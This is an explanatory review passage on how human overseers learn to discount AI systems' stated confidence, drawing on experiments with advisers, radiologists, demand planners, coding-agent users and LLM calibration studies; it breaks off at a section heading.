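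Participants also lost little by taking confidence at face value. It led to a different choice from the correct rule on only about a third of the bets, and the stakes on those were small. Suppose the well-calibrated adviser states 80% confidence and the underconfident one states 70%, but is right 85% of the time when it does. If their errors are independent, the underconfident adviser will be right in about 59% of such disagreements, so someone who always backs the well-calibrated one will lose slightly more often than they win. Participants also saw no results while they were betting. Stanciu and Fiser call for a replication with larger differences, and they note that people may have read the unnumbered slider in their own way.

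People may also think less of a badly calibrated adviser but follow the advice just as much. In *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), 184 people estimated strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photos. An adviser suggested a ten-pound range and was either very sure (95% on average) or unsure (30%). Some advisers were right on all the first five photos and others were wrong on all five, and participants learned the true weight each time.

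Participants rated accurate advisers as more credible when the advisers were sure (4.0 on average) than when they were unsure (3.7), and inaccurate advisers as less credible when they were sure (2.2) than when they were unsure (2.8). But calibration made no significant difference to how much weight participants gave the advice, which depended only on accuracy. They moved 84% of the way towards an accurate adviser's suggestion and 54% of the way towards an inaccurate one's.

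As Stanciu and Fiser point out, participants in this experiment had nothing to gain by adjusting for confidence, because each adviser was either always right or always wrong. An adviser who has been wrong five times out of five deserves little weight, whether they claim 95% or 30% confidence. It is more troubling that people still moved about halfway (54%) towards an adviser who had missed every time, perhaps because the researchers had told them the adviser had seen a full-body picture.

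### Reading confidence from labels and prose

Overseers who take an AI's stated confidence at face value do worst when that confidence is unrelated to accuracy. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each one, saw a simulated AI's advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 points when the label matched the advice's accuracy (high on a right answer or low on a wrong one), compared with 2 points when the label was misleading.

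This comparison doesn't test whether people can correct a constant bias. Fregosi and colleagues describe single answers as calibrated or miscalibrated, but calibration usually means a property of many answers. A perfectly calibrated AI is still wrong on a tenth of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, and an overseer can't tell in advance which ones. The labels were appropriate on eight puzzles, misleading on seven and neutral on five, so they carried very little information over the whole session and participants could have ignored them with little loss.

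Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants partly sensed the mismatch. People rated advice with a fitting label as slightly more useful (2.21 versus 2.09 on a four-point scale), and they were more likely to reject right answers when the label was misleading. A simpler explanation for the rejections is that participants followed the labels. A right answer with a misleading label is one marked "low confidence", and people reject low-confidence advice more often.

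Chat assistants often give no confidence label or percentage, so overseers have to judge confidence from the prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a language model's explanation of its answer and estimate the probability that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all of which are now old. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, although the answers were no more accurate.

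Steyvers and colleagues then had the models open their explanations with wording that expressed low, medium or high certainty. The default explanations had not conveyed the probability that the model internally gave to its answer. When the new wording matched that probability, people's estimates came closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

The effect of length is a problem for discount rules because a rule adjusts the confidence an overseer reads into an answer. An overseer who takes length as a sign of certainty will start from a higher figure for a long answer than for a short one that is just as likely to be right, and applying the same correction to both will leave the difference in place. The overseer could learn the right average discount for an assistant and still trust its long answers too much and its short ones too little.

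### Why people learn in some experiments and not in others

These findings are hard to reconcile with Li and Steyvers's experiment, in which most participants learned a roughly correct rule in 50 trials. The table compares that experiment with the three most similar ones.

| Experiment | Outcomes shown | Participants had their own view of the answer | Size of the bias | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
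| Li and Steyvers | After every prediction | No | About 23 points in the middle of the scale | Most people corrected for it |
| Stanciu and Fiser | While watching, but not while betting | No | 15 points | No constant correction |
| Li and colleagues, first experiment | Never | Yes | 10 points | Most people didn't notice |
| Sah and colleagues, first study | After each of the first five estimates | Yes | Extreme (95% sure and always wrong) | Credibility fell, but weight followed accuracy alone |

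**Outcome feedback** has the best support as an explanation, because researchers have tested it in randomized experiments. In one experiment from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with a language model. On the first four questions, some participants always got arguments for the right answer, and others always got arguments for the wrong one. On the fifth, all participants got arguments for a wrong answer after they had given the right one with about 95% confidence.

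On the fifth question, participants who had learned the correct answer after each of the first four conversations gave in to the previously reliable model 67% of the time and to the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be chance. Four outcomes were enough to make people treat the two models very differently, but they also made people easier to mislead when the model had a good record.

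Jones and colleagues varied the model's accuracy but not its stated confidence, so their result concerns baseline trust. It also suggests that people can be vaguely aware of a problem without acting on it. In an earlier experiment without feedback, participants said the always-wrong model made more mistakes than the always-right one, but they followed its advice on the last question about as often (89% versus 90%).

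But feedback is not always enough. Stanciu and Fiser's participants saw 120 outcomes. In the data Biswas and colleagues reanalyzed, people saw the correct answer after every trial, yet their rating of the AI moved by less than five points in 76% of cases.

People who leave their rating unchanged may still have changed their belief, since, as Biswas and colleagues point out, they may have been rounding or tired. A small change is also often the correct response. If a belief that the AI is right 70% of the time rests on 30 past answers, one more right answer should raise it by only one point, and one more wrong answer should lower it by about two. Ignoring one such result causes almost no error, but the error may become large if a person ignores 30 in a row.

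The reanalysis found little sign that a particular kind of person fails to update. Scores for AI literacy, enjoyment of hard thinking and general trust in automation did not predict whose ratings stayed flat, and many people whose ratings stayed flat in one task changed them in another. These results give little reason to expect general training about AI to make overseers better at learning corrections.

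**Making predictions** may matter as well as seeing outcomes. Li and Steyvers's participants made a prediction on every trial, so anyone who took the overconfident AI at face value was repeatedly wrong. Stanciu and Fiser's participants mostly watched, and they stopped getting feedback when they had to bet. Under the learning rule described in the previous section, someone who never forms an estimate has no prediction error to learn from. This explanation fits both results, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

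**Having confidence as the only cue** doesn't guarantee that people learn a correction. Li and Steyvers's participants couldn't work out the answers themselves, and Stanciu and Fiser's couldn't see the pictures. But Stanciu and Fiser's participants were choosing between two advisers, so they could back whoever sounded surer. Comparing two confidence figures is easier than deciding what a single AI's 70% means.

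**Having their own opinion** could help or hurt people, and the experiments don't isolate its effect. It does give some protection against bad advice. On the first question in two of Jones and colleagues' experiments, before the model had a track record, people who disagreed with the model adopted its answer 84% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong. Participants felt very sure about these questions. On questions where they felt unsure, they were no more likely to adopt a right answer than a wrong one, and those are the questions on which people most need an AI.

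**The size of the bias** determines how many outcomes a person needs to see to detect it. That number varies with the inverse square of the gap between confidence and accuracy. If an AI is right 70% of the time, a gap of 23 points can be distinguished from chance, using the usual threshold of two standard errors, after about 16 outcomes. A gap of 15 points takes about 37 outcomes, and a gap of 10 takes about 84. The bias in Li and colleagues' study was therefore too small to detect in ten photos, but Stanciu and Fiser's participants had ample data.

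Many real biases are hard to detect. An overseer would need to check about 50 answers that GPT-5.2 marked 95% confident to be reasonably sure of the ten-point gap that Dai and Wang found at that confidence level. People who form a correction after a handful of memorable errors are mostly reacting to chance.

### Outcomes the overseer never sees

In all of these experiments, researchers decided which outcomes people saw. At work, what overseers see depends partly on their own decisions, because they often never learn whether an output they rejected was right. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, give the example of college admissions, where a college can't observe how an applicant it turned down would have done. A programmer who discards an AI's suggested fix and writes a different one rarely goes back to test the first.

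This selective feedback makes excessive distrust last longer than excessive trust. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time when it states 60%, but after a few early failures an overseer reads its 60% as 45%. The overseer rejects any answer they think is less than 50% likely to be right, so they reject all of these. If they saw the outcomes, the average prediction error would be 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35. With a learning rate of 0.3 for baseline trust, close to the lower of the rates that Li and Steyvers estimated for the overconfident AI, two such answers would bring the estimate back to about 50%. But the overseer doesn't see the outcomes, so the estimate stays at 45% however often the AI is right.

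Overseers are more likely to notice when they trust an AI too much than when they trust it too little. An overseer who treats a worse AI's stated 60% confidence as 75% will accept its answers, and some of the wrong ones will cause visible trouble. An underconfident AI's bias is therefore harder to learn outside the laboratory, although Li and Steyvers's participants learned it at least as well as they learned the overconfident AI's.

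Overconfidence can also go unnoticed if overseers accept confident answers without checking them. In a second study with 377 people, Sah and colleagues gave some participants free feedback on the adviser, gave others none, and let the rest buy it before each photo for one lottery ticket. This price was high, at half the most a participant could earn per photo, and those given the option bought feedback only 22% of the time. On average, they bought it 1.6 times out of five when the adviser was unsure but only 0.6 times when the adviser was very sure.

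Participants were therefore least likely to check the advisers whose errors they could have learned most from. Those who bought no feedback moved 83% of the way towards a confident adviser's suggestion and 42% of the way towards an unsure one's. Those who bought some moved about equally far towards both (67% and 68%). Participants chose whether to buy feedback, so the two groups may have differed from the start. But participants randomly assigned to receive no feedback behaved much like the non-buyers, moving 93% of the way towards confident advisers and 60% of the way towards unsure ones, whether or not the advice was accurate.

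An overseer who rejects the AI's unsure answers and accepts its sure ones unchecked may rarely find out which answers were right. That overseer will then learn less from months of use than Li and Steyvers's participants learned from 50 trials. One remedy is to check a few answers at random, including some the overseer would otherwise have rejected, because only those can show that the overseer is rejecting too many.

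### Agreement as a substitute for outcomes

People who don't learn whether an AI's predictions were right judge it by whether it agrees with them. Lu and Yin asked 301 people to predict, with a model's help, whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. Most people feel sure of their answers on the first 20 cases used in the study. Lu and Yin designed three models that matched the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases. All three were right on exactly 70%, and nobody learned any outcomes.

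All participants then received the same advice on ten harder cases. Those whose model had more often agreed with them followed the advice more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They also rated the model more accurate, competent and reliable.

People most trusted the model that agreed with them most, although the one that agreed least would have helped them more. Most people were confidently wrong on six of the first 20 cases. The most agreeable model repeated all six of the majority's mistakes, so it could add nothing to what most people already thought. To keep the models' accuracy equal, Lu and Yin had to make the least agreeable model right on all six of those cases and wrong on six others that people could answer by themselves.

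Even without shared mistakes, agreement is a weak signal of accuracy. On a question with two possible answers, an overseer who is right with probability q will agree with an AI that is right with probability p at this rate, if their errors are independent:

agreement rate = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

An overseer who is right 65% of the time will agree with a 70%-accurate AI on 56% of questions and with a 90%-accurate AI on 62%. A 20-point difference in accuracy therefore produces only a 6-point difference in agreement. An overseer who is only guessing will agree with any AI on 50% of questions, regardless of the AI's accuracy.

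An overseer who judges an AI by agreement instead of outcomes can learn a badly wrong correction. Suppose an AI states 90% and is right 90% of the time, so it needs no correction. Its overseer agrees with it on 62% of questions, counts every disagreement as the AI's error, and concludes that the AI is right only 62% of the time when it states 90%. In log-odds, this is a shift of about −1.7, larger than the −1.35 shift that turns a stated 90% into 70%. As an AI gets better relative to its overseer, more of its apparent errors are the overseer's own.

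Lu and Yin found that telling people the model's accuracy could override this habit. In their second experiment, 466 people did the same task, but after the first 20 cases they learned that the model had been right in either 50% or 80% of those cases. From then on, people followed the model more if it had been right 80% of the time, and how often it had agreed with them no longer had a clear effect. If anything, an accurate model that had often disagreed with people gained influence, perhaps because they realized that many of the mistakes had been theirs.

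## How professionals adjust algorithmic advice at work

Most of the experiments so far tested volunteers on an unfamiliar task. People who review algorithmic outputs for a living have had more practice, and they often know things about a case that the algorithm doesn't. Both advantages should help them form good corrections. Professionals do form habits, but few of the habits researchers have measured correct for an algorithm's bias.

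### One weight for every case

Suppose an algorithm uses past sales to forecast that a shop will sell 100 units of a product next month. The manager knows about a promotion that isn't in the algorithm's data and forecasts 140. If the manager averages the two, the final forecast is 120, which leaves out half of the increase the manager expected from the promotion. For a second product, the algorithm again forecasts 100. The manager has no extra information but guesses 120, and averages the two to get 110. That is probably worse than the algorithm's forecast, because the manager's guess added only noise.

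In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong describe how people average their own prediction with an algorithm's and keep the weights constant, whether or not they have valuable private information. They call this habit naive advice weighting. In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They stayed too close to the algorithm when their private information was valuable and strayed too far from it when it wasn't. The habit increased prediction error by 20% to 61%.

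A little algebra shows why no constant weight works. Let P be the effect of the private information, e the random error in the person's own forecast, and k the weight on that forecast. If the algorithm is right about everything else, the error in the final forecast is:

k × e − (1 − k) × P

The average squared error is smallest when k = P² / (P² + σ²), where σ is the typical size of e. If the manager's guesses are typically off by 20 units, the best k is 0.8 for a promotion worth 40 units, 0.5 for one worth 20, and zero when there is no promotion. A manager who always uses 0.5 therefore has the best k only when the promotion is worth 20 units.

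Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two remedies. In a second experiment, they told participants which inputs the algorithm used but not how it worked. This helped people judge when they had information the algorithm lacked, and it reduced prediction error by 25%. In a third experiment, they discouraged people from averaging the algorithm's prediction with their own and encouraged them to depart from it only because of such information. This reduced error by 34%.

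The second remedy resembles the proposal in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* to ask people how much the algorithm should adjust for information it lacks, instead of asking for their own forecast. The paper proves, in simplified models, that this question leads to more accurate predictions when people make random errors. An adjustment includes only people's errors about the information the algorithm lacks, while a forecast also includes their errors about the parts the algorithm handles well.

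### Radiologists with a better-than-average AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 227 professional radiologists, who used chest X-rays to estimate the probability that past patients had various conditions. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the round, they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI used only the X-ray.

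Most of the radiologists read each patient's X-ray once, but 68 read the same X-rays with and without the AI, which let the researchers estimate how those radiologists used it. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared every estimate with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI agreed with the specialists more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. Its AUROC was 0.85, and an ideal combination of AI and radiologist would have reached 0.88. When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their own estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve significantly on average. Clinical history, by contrast, brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' verdict.

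Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. The AI helped when it predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and it did harm when its prediction was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed the performance of those who were already confident that a condition was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a rule in log-odds. In the version that best fits the data, it is:

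log-odds of final estimate = 0.26 × AI's evidence + 0.88 × log-odds of own reading

The AI's evidence is the log-odds of its prediction minus the log-odds of the condition's base rate (how common it is among these patients). The estimate therefore rises when the prediction is above the base rate and falls when it is below. An ideal radiologist would give both terms a weight of 1, but would count only the part of the AI's evidence that wasn't already in their own reading.

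The radiologists departed from this ideal by giving the AI about a quarter of the proper weight and by treating its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same image. The example below assumes a base rate of 20%.

| Own reading | AI's prediction | What the AI adds | Final estimate under the fitted rule | Ideal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | Nothing, because both reacted to the same shadow | 47% | 40% |
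| 20% | 5% | All of its evidence is new | 16% | 5% |

In the first row, the radiologist raises their estimate because of the shadow, then raises it again when the AI reports the same thing. In the second, the AI has good grounds to rule the condition out, but the radiologist barely changes their estimate. Giving the AI more weight would correct the second error but worsen the first, so no single weight corrects both.

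The data support this. Where the rule implies that radiologists would move in the right direction but not far enough, the AI brought their estimates 9.5 percentage points closer to the specialists' verdict, while an ideal radiologist would have moved 20.8 points closer. Where the rule implies a move in the wrong direction, the AI pushed their estimates 4.2 points further away, while an ideal radiologist would have moved 8.5 points closer.

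#### Whether the low weight is a discount

The radiologists gave the AI's stated confidence a weight of only 0.26, but probably not because they doubted the AI. Only 16% of them said afterwards that they thought it was inaccurate. In a separate fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people responded too little to an AI more because they overrated their own information than because they underrated the AI. If radiologists do the same, a better estimate of the AI's accuracy would hardly change the weight they give it.

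There is also a hint that radiologists gave the AI's prediction a roughly constant weight. Those with the clinical history had information the AI lacked, so they had a reason to move less towards its prediction. But Agarwal and colleagues found no significant difference in how far radiologists moved with and without the history. The history improved accuracy only slightly, though, so the ideal difference may have been too small to detect.

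The 0.26 also averages over people who behaved quite differently. The AI made 48% of radiologists more accurate and the rest less accurate. According to follow-up research that Agarwal and colleagues cite, neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicts who gains, but radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gain more.

The experiment measured how radiologists used a tool that was new to them, and they may use it differently after a year. They prepared with instructions, a video and 50 example X-rays with the AI's output. About 60% had used some AI tool for radiology before. The AI dates from 2019, and giving its predictions the same low weight in every case would reduce accuracy more if the AI were better. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, with the AI they tested, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who can't see its prediction.

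### Company forecasters who adjust by habit

Demand planners have worked with algorithmic advice for decades. According to *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), most supply-chain companies use software to forecast each product's sales from its past sales, and planners then adjust the forecast for exceptional circumstances they know about. Planners can compare both the software's forecast and their own with actual sales, which gives them an advantage over overseers who never learn whether an output they rejected was right.

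*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, by Fildes, Goodwin, Lawrence and Nikolopoulos, examined more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of the companies, adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help the most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic about sales.

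Planners' large adjustments helped, so planners must often have based them on real information, such as a promotion or a lost customer. If they had been guessing, their large adjustments would have done by far the most damage. When a planner changes an unbiased forecast for no good reason, the average squared error rises by the square of the change, so a change of 4 units adds 16 and a change of 40 units adds 1,600.

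Small adjustments look more like habit. *Forecasting in supply chain companies* (2011) reports that most adjustments at four companies were small, and that these small changes often reduced accuracy and wasted managers' time. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) conclude that planners adjust forecasts far too often, and ask whether planners might do as well with half as many changes.

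Some reasons for adjusting forecasts are unrelated to new information. In later work covering about 147,000 forecasts from six studies, Fildes and Goodwin mention optimism and a large error in the previous forecast. Sales vary from month to month, so a planner who raises the next forecast after every shortfall is mostly reacting to random variation.

A fixed correction could still be useful here if applied to the planners' adjustments rather than the software's forecasts. Upward adjustments had a consistent bias, so a company could shrink them by a measured amount before using them. Fildes and colleagues built statistical models to do this.

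### Experienced users of coding agents

The best field data for current AI systems come from software development. Coding agents read files, edit code and run commands for a user. Developers can supervise them by approving each action in advance, interrupting when something goes wrong, or reviewing the finished code.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how these habits differ with experience of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that people stop approving each step and start watching for trouble instead.

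This account is plausible, but the figures compare people at different levels of experience and don't show that any individual changed. The approval data cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Anthropic also notes that manual approval is the default, so some of the increase may come from people discovering that they can change it. It adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

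Users interrupt agents for reasons other than errors, so a count of interruptions is not a count of errors. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 19% because users had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of real coding-agent sessions from 707 software repositories, makes a more useful distinction between users who redirect the agent, users who undo or refuse its work, and users who report that its output is broken. Only reports of broken output are direct evidence that the agent was wrong, if the user is right.

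#### Approval without reading

A high approval rate is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to run a command but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. The company takes the 97% as a sign that many people approve by reflex, but it could equally mean that 97% of the commands were fine and users judged them correctly.

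In another experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through, replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some relaxation is reasonable, since 50 harmless commands are evidence that the next will be harmless too, but a tester who read the dangerous command should have caught it.

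The testers were not working on their own code and may have cared less than usual. Anthropic also had a reason to emphasise the weakness of human approval, because it was announcing an automated replacement for it. Even so, better-informed judgement of the agent doesn't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%.

Reviewing finished code takes more effort, and developers also take shortcuts when they do it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research in which developers found unfamiliar agent-written code hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as proof that it was correct. It also cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Relying on passing tests is a rule of thumb, but it would not change with how confident the agent seemed.

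#### What usage logs leave out

To find out whether a developer has learned a discount rule, researchers need to know, for each output, the AI's stated confidence, how likely the developer thought the output was to be right, and whether it was right. Usage logs record approvals and interruptions but rarely the developer's estimate, and whether the code was right often becomes clear only after the session ends.

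A drop in checking is therefore not a measured correction for confidence, and it may not be a mistake either. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People who check a better agent less often may be responding correctly, or they may have become careless while the agent happened to improve.

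Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to linking supervision with results. It covers about 400,000 sessions and rates how well each user seemed to understand the task. Each instruction from a novice led to about five actions by the agent, compared with about 12 for an expert. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher.

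These results are weaker evidence than they seem that experts know when to trust the agent. Claude assigned the expertise ratings from the transcripts, partly based on what users asked the agent to verify and whether users corrected the agent or the agent corrected them. Good supervision was therefore part of the definition of expertise. The measure of success also came from the transcripts, and Anthropic could not see whether anyone went on to use the code.

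### Three behaviours that look alike

Overseers who use an AI's advice in different ways can be indistinguishable from outside. Suppose an AI states 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time. One overseer always gives the AI's estimate and their own equal weight. Having no opinion about the answer (50%), they average the two and arrive at 70%. A second has learned to correct for the AI's overconfidence with a log-odds shift of −1.35, and also arrives at 70%. A third makes no estimate, but always checks three in ten answers at random and accepts the rest. Only the second overseer knows anything about how the AI's confidence relates to its accuracy.

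The differences appear when the situation changes.

| Situation | Constant weight | Correction for bias | Fixed rate of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI states 90%, overseer has no opinion | 70% | 70% | Checks 3 in 10 |
| AI states 99%, overseer has no opinion | 75% | 96% | Checks 3 in 10 |
| AI states 90%, overseer already thinks the answer is 80% likely | 85% | 70%, before adding the overseer's own evidence | Checks 3 in 10 |

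The radiologists most resemble the overseer with a constant weight. Demand planners make both large, well-informed adjustments and small, habitual ones, but they are adjusting sales forecasts, not correcting for how confident the software said it was. The coding-agent data mostly describe how often people check the agents' work.

Each behaviour also needs a different remedy. Overseers who always give the AI's advice the same weight need help to recognise when they know something the AI doesn't, as in Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiments. Those whose correction for the AI's bias is out of date need new figures on its accuracy. Those who check a fixed share of answers, whatever the AI's confidence, will catch about that share of the errors. They would catch more with the same effort if they concentrated on the answers most likely to be wrong.

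A deployer could find out which behaviour its users show by recording the AI's stated confidence with each output and asking a small sample of users for their own estimate before and after they see it. It would also need to check the accuracy of a random sample of outputs, including some that users rejected.

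## Why one correction does not fit every task

An overseer can learn a rule for discounting an AI's confidence that is correct for one set of tasks but wrong for another, even if the AI has not changed. This is likely with language models because their confidence changes less with the difficulty of a question than their accuracy does, so they tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

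### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (May 2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues gave six sets of questions to eleven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They registered their analysis plan in advance. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and have since had successors. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

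That nine-point gap describes few of the question sets well. The table gives simple averages over the eleven models.

| Question set | Stated confidence | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from a law-school admission test | 84% | 59% |
| Judging supplied answers, about half of them false | 69% | 52% |
| True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% |
| Predicting a person's age at death | 61% | 53% |
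| Science trivia | 91% | 96% |
| Reading comprehension from a college admission test | 82% | 94% |

An overseer who subtracted nine points everywhere would increase the error on the last two sets, where the AI is underconfident and the overseer should adjust its confidence upward. On reading comprehension, the correction would turn 82% into 73% and widen the error from 12 points to 21. On science trivia, it would widen the error from 5 points to 14.

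Some of this pattern follows from arithmetic, because a model that is right 96% of the time can be overconfident by at most four points but underconfident by far more. Sorting question sets by accuracy therefore makes the easy ones look less overconfident. To avoid this problem, Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test whose difficulty they set themselves. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the real probability.

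With a margin of one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, and their real probability of being right was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. From the hardest questions to the easiest, confidence rose by 46 percentage points, while the probability of being right rose by 82. People show the same pattern, and Michael and colleagues attribute it in both cases to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy, which makes it change less than accuracy does.

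A single rule can correct this error if it has a steep slope. Fitting the LifeEval averages in log-odds gives an intercept of b = −0.76 and a slope of w = 2.26, which lowers a stated 34% to about 10%, raises 80.5% to 92% and leaves 65% unchanged. But the rule works only because confidence rose at least somewhat as the questions got easier, and this varied by model. Across LifeEval questions, the correlation between stated confidence and the real probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. Claude Haiku 3's stated confidence averaged about 80% and hardly changed with difficulty, so no slope would have helped.

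The reasoning models' advantage may be exaggerated, because life tables are public and more than 70% of the LifeEval responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed strong signs of drawing on them. The hard-easy pattern remained when Michael and colleagues kept only responses without any such signs, but that left just 45 of the 751 questions for DeepSeek-R1 and 35 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A single correction may not work across different kinds of task, even if its slope is steep. GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 79% on reading comprehension, where it was right 93% of the time, and 86% on the law-school puzzles, where it was right 36% of the time. An overseer who judged by stated confidence would have trusted the puzzle answers more. A correction with a positive slope would still rank the puzzles higher, so it cannot match the average accuracy on both tasks.

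Overseers also can't rely on their own sense of what is hard. Four of the eleven models solved at least 95% of the same puzzles, while the other seven solved between 29% and 45%. GPT-o3, one of the four, was underconfident: its stated confidence was 82%, but it got 97% right. This comparison rests on only 86 puzzles, because Michael and colleagues dropped every question that any model failed to answer in a usable form. The right correction depends on how hard a task is for the model in use, which an overseer can learn only by checking that model's answers.

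### A correction learned from mixed work

Suppose that when an AI states 80%, it is right 90% of the time on easy tasks and 50% of the time on hard ones. An overseer who sees equal numbers of both finds that these answers are right 70% of the time, and learns to read 80% as 70%. That reading is 20 points too low for the easy tasks and 20 points too high for the hard ones.

If h is the share of hard tasks, the AI's actual accuracy is 90 − 40h percent. Each ten-point rise in that share lowers accuracy by four points, while the AI still states 80% confidence.

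| Share of hard tasks | Answers stated at 80% that are right | Reading 80% as 70% | Taking 80% at face value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 20 points too low | 10 points too low |
| 25% | 80% | 10 points too low | Correct |
| 50% | 70% | Correct | 10 points too high |
| 75% | 60% | 10 points too high | 20 points too high |
| 100% | 50% | 20 points too high | 30 points too high |

If all the tasks are hard, the corrected confidence is 20 points too high, though still more accurate than with no correction. It is 20 points too low if all the tasks are easy. The overseer does better to accept the AI's stated confidence whenever fewer than 37.5% of tasks are hard.

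The consequences depend on how the overseer uses the estimate. An overseer who checks only answers they think are less than 60% likely to be right will check none of the answers stated at 80% in a week of only hard tasks, even though half of them are wrong. Another overseer, who checks anything below 75%, will check all the answers stated at 80% in a week of only easy tasks and find that one in ten is wrong.

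Neither overseer would notice the mismatch immediately. By the two-standard-error test used earlier to detect a bias, the first would need about 25 outcomes to tell 50% from the expected 70%, and the second would need about nine to tell 90% from 70%. The first overseer isn't checking any of these answers, so they may never learn the outcomes.

When the mix of easy and hard tasks stays even, the rule is still right only on average. For answers stated at 80%, it is 20 points too low on easy tasks and 20 points too high on hard ones. An overseer who can tell easy tasks from hard ones should use two rules, reading 80% as 90% on easy tasks and as 50% on hard ones. These are shifts of +0.81 and −1.39 in log-odds.

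### The same answer, asked about differently

The confidence figure an AI states also depends on how someone asks for it. Kim and Kang's experiment showed the same effect in the probabilities models assign to their own words.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* isolates one cause of overconfidence. The researchers showed a model a multiple-choice question with a candidate answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as the user's suggestion. Nothing else of substance differed, but six open models were more confident in the answers that appeared as their own. On a broad knowledge test, the average difference was 16 points when the researchers measured the probability of the word "true", 18 points when the models wrote a percentage, and 27 points when they chose a phrase such as "somewhat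 high". The paper's headline figure, up to 26% more confidence, refers to the last measure.

The averages hide large differences between models. For confidence expressed in words, the gap was under 3 points for the larger Llama 3.1 model and 46 points for the larger Qwen3. GPT-5.2 had gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points on the three measures.

The design probably makes the effect look bigger than it would be for a typical user. The researchers asked about all four options for each question, so three-quarters of the answers attributed to the models were wrong, and many were answers the models would not have chosen. A model's confidence in the four options should total 100%, but the total averaged between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own. On open-ended questions, school mathematics and common misconceptions, the average gaps were smaller, at 8 to 20 points.

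Even a gap of that size would make a learned correction inaccurate. An overseer who usually asks "how sure are you?" in the same conversation might learn a discount from the replies. If they then paste an answer into a new conversation and ask whether it is right, they will tend to get a lower figure, and the old discount will reduce it too much.

Small changes of wording do less harm, though changing the request for confidence matters more than changing the request for an answer. Xia and colleagues measured how stable stated confidence was, with 1 as perfect stability. It scored 0.986 when they reworded the request for an answer and 0.913 when they changed the request for confidence, for example by varying the scale or replacing "confidence" with "certainty" or "probability". *I-CALM* (2026) tried four wordings of a prompt with GPT-4o mini, a small older model, and found that they did not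 strongly affect its stated confidence. An overseer can therefore worry less about exact phrasing than about whether the model is judging its own answer, and on what scale.

### A task where confidence carried almost no information

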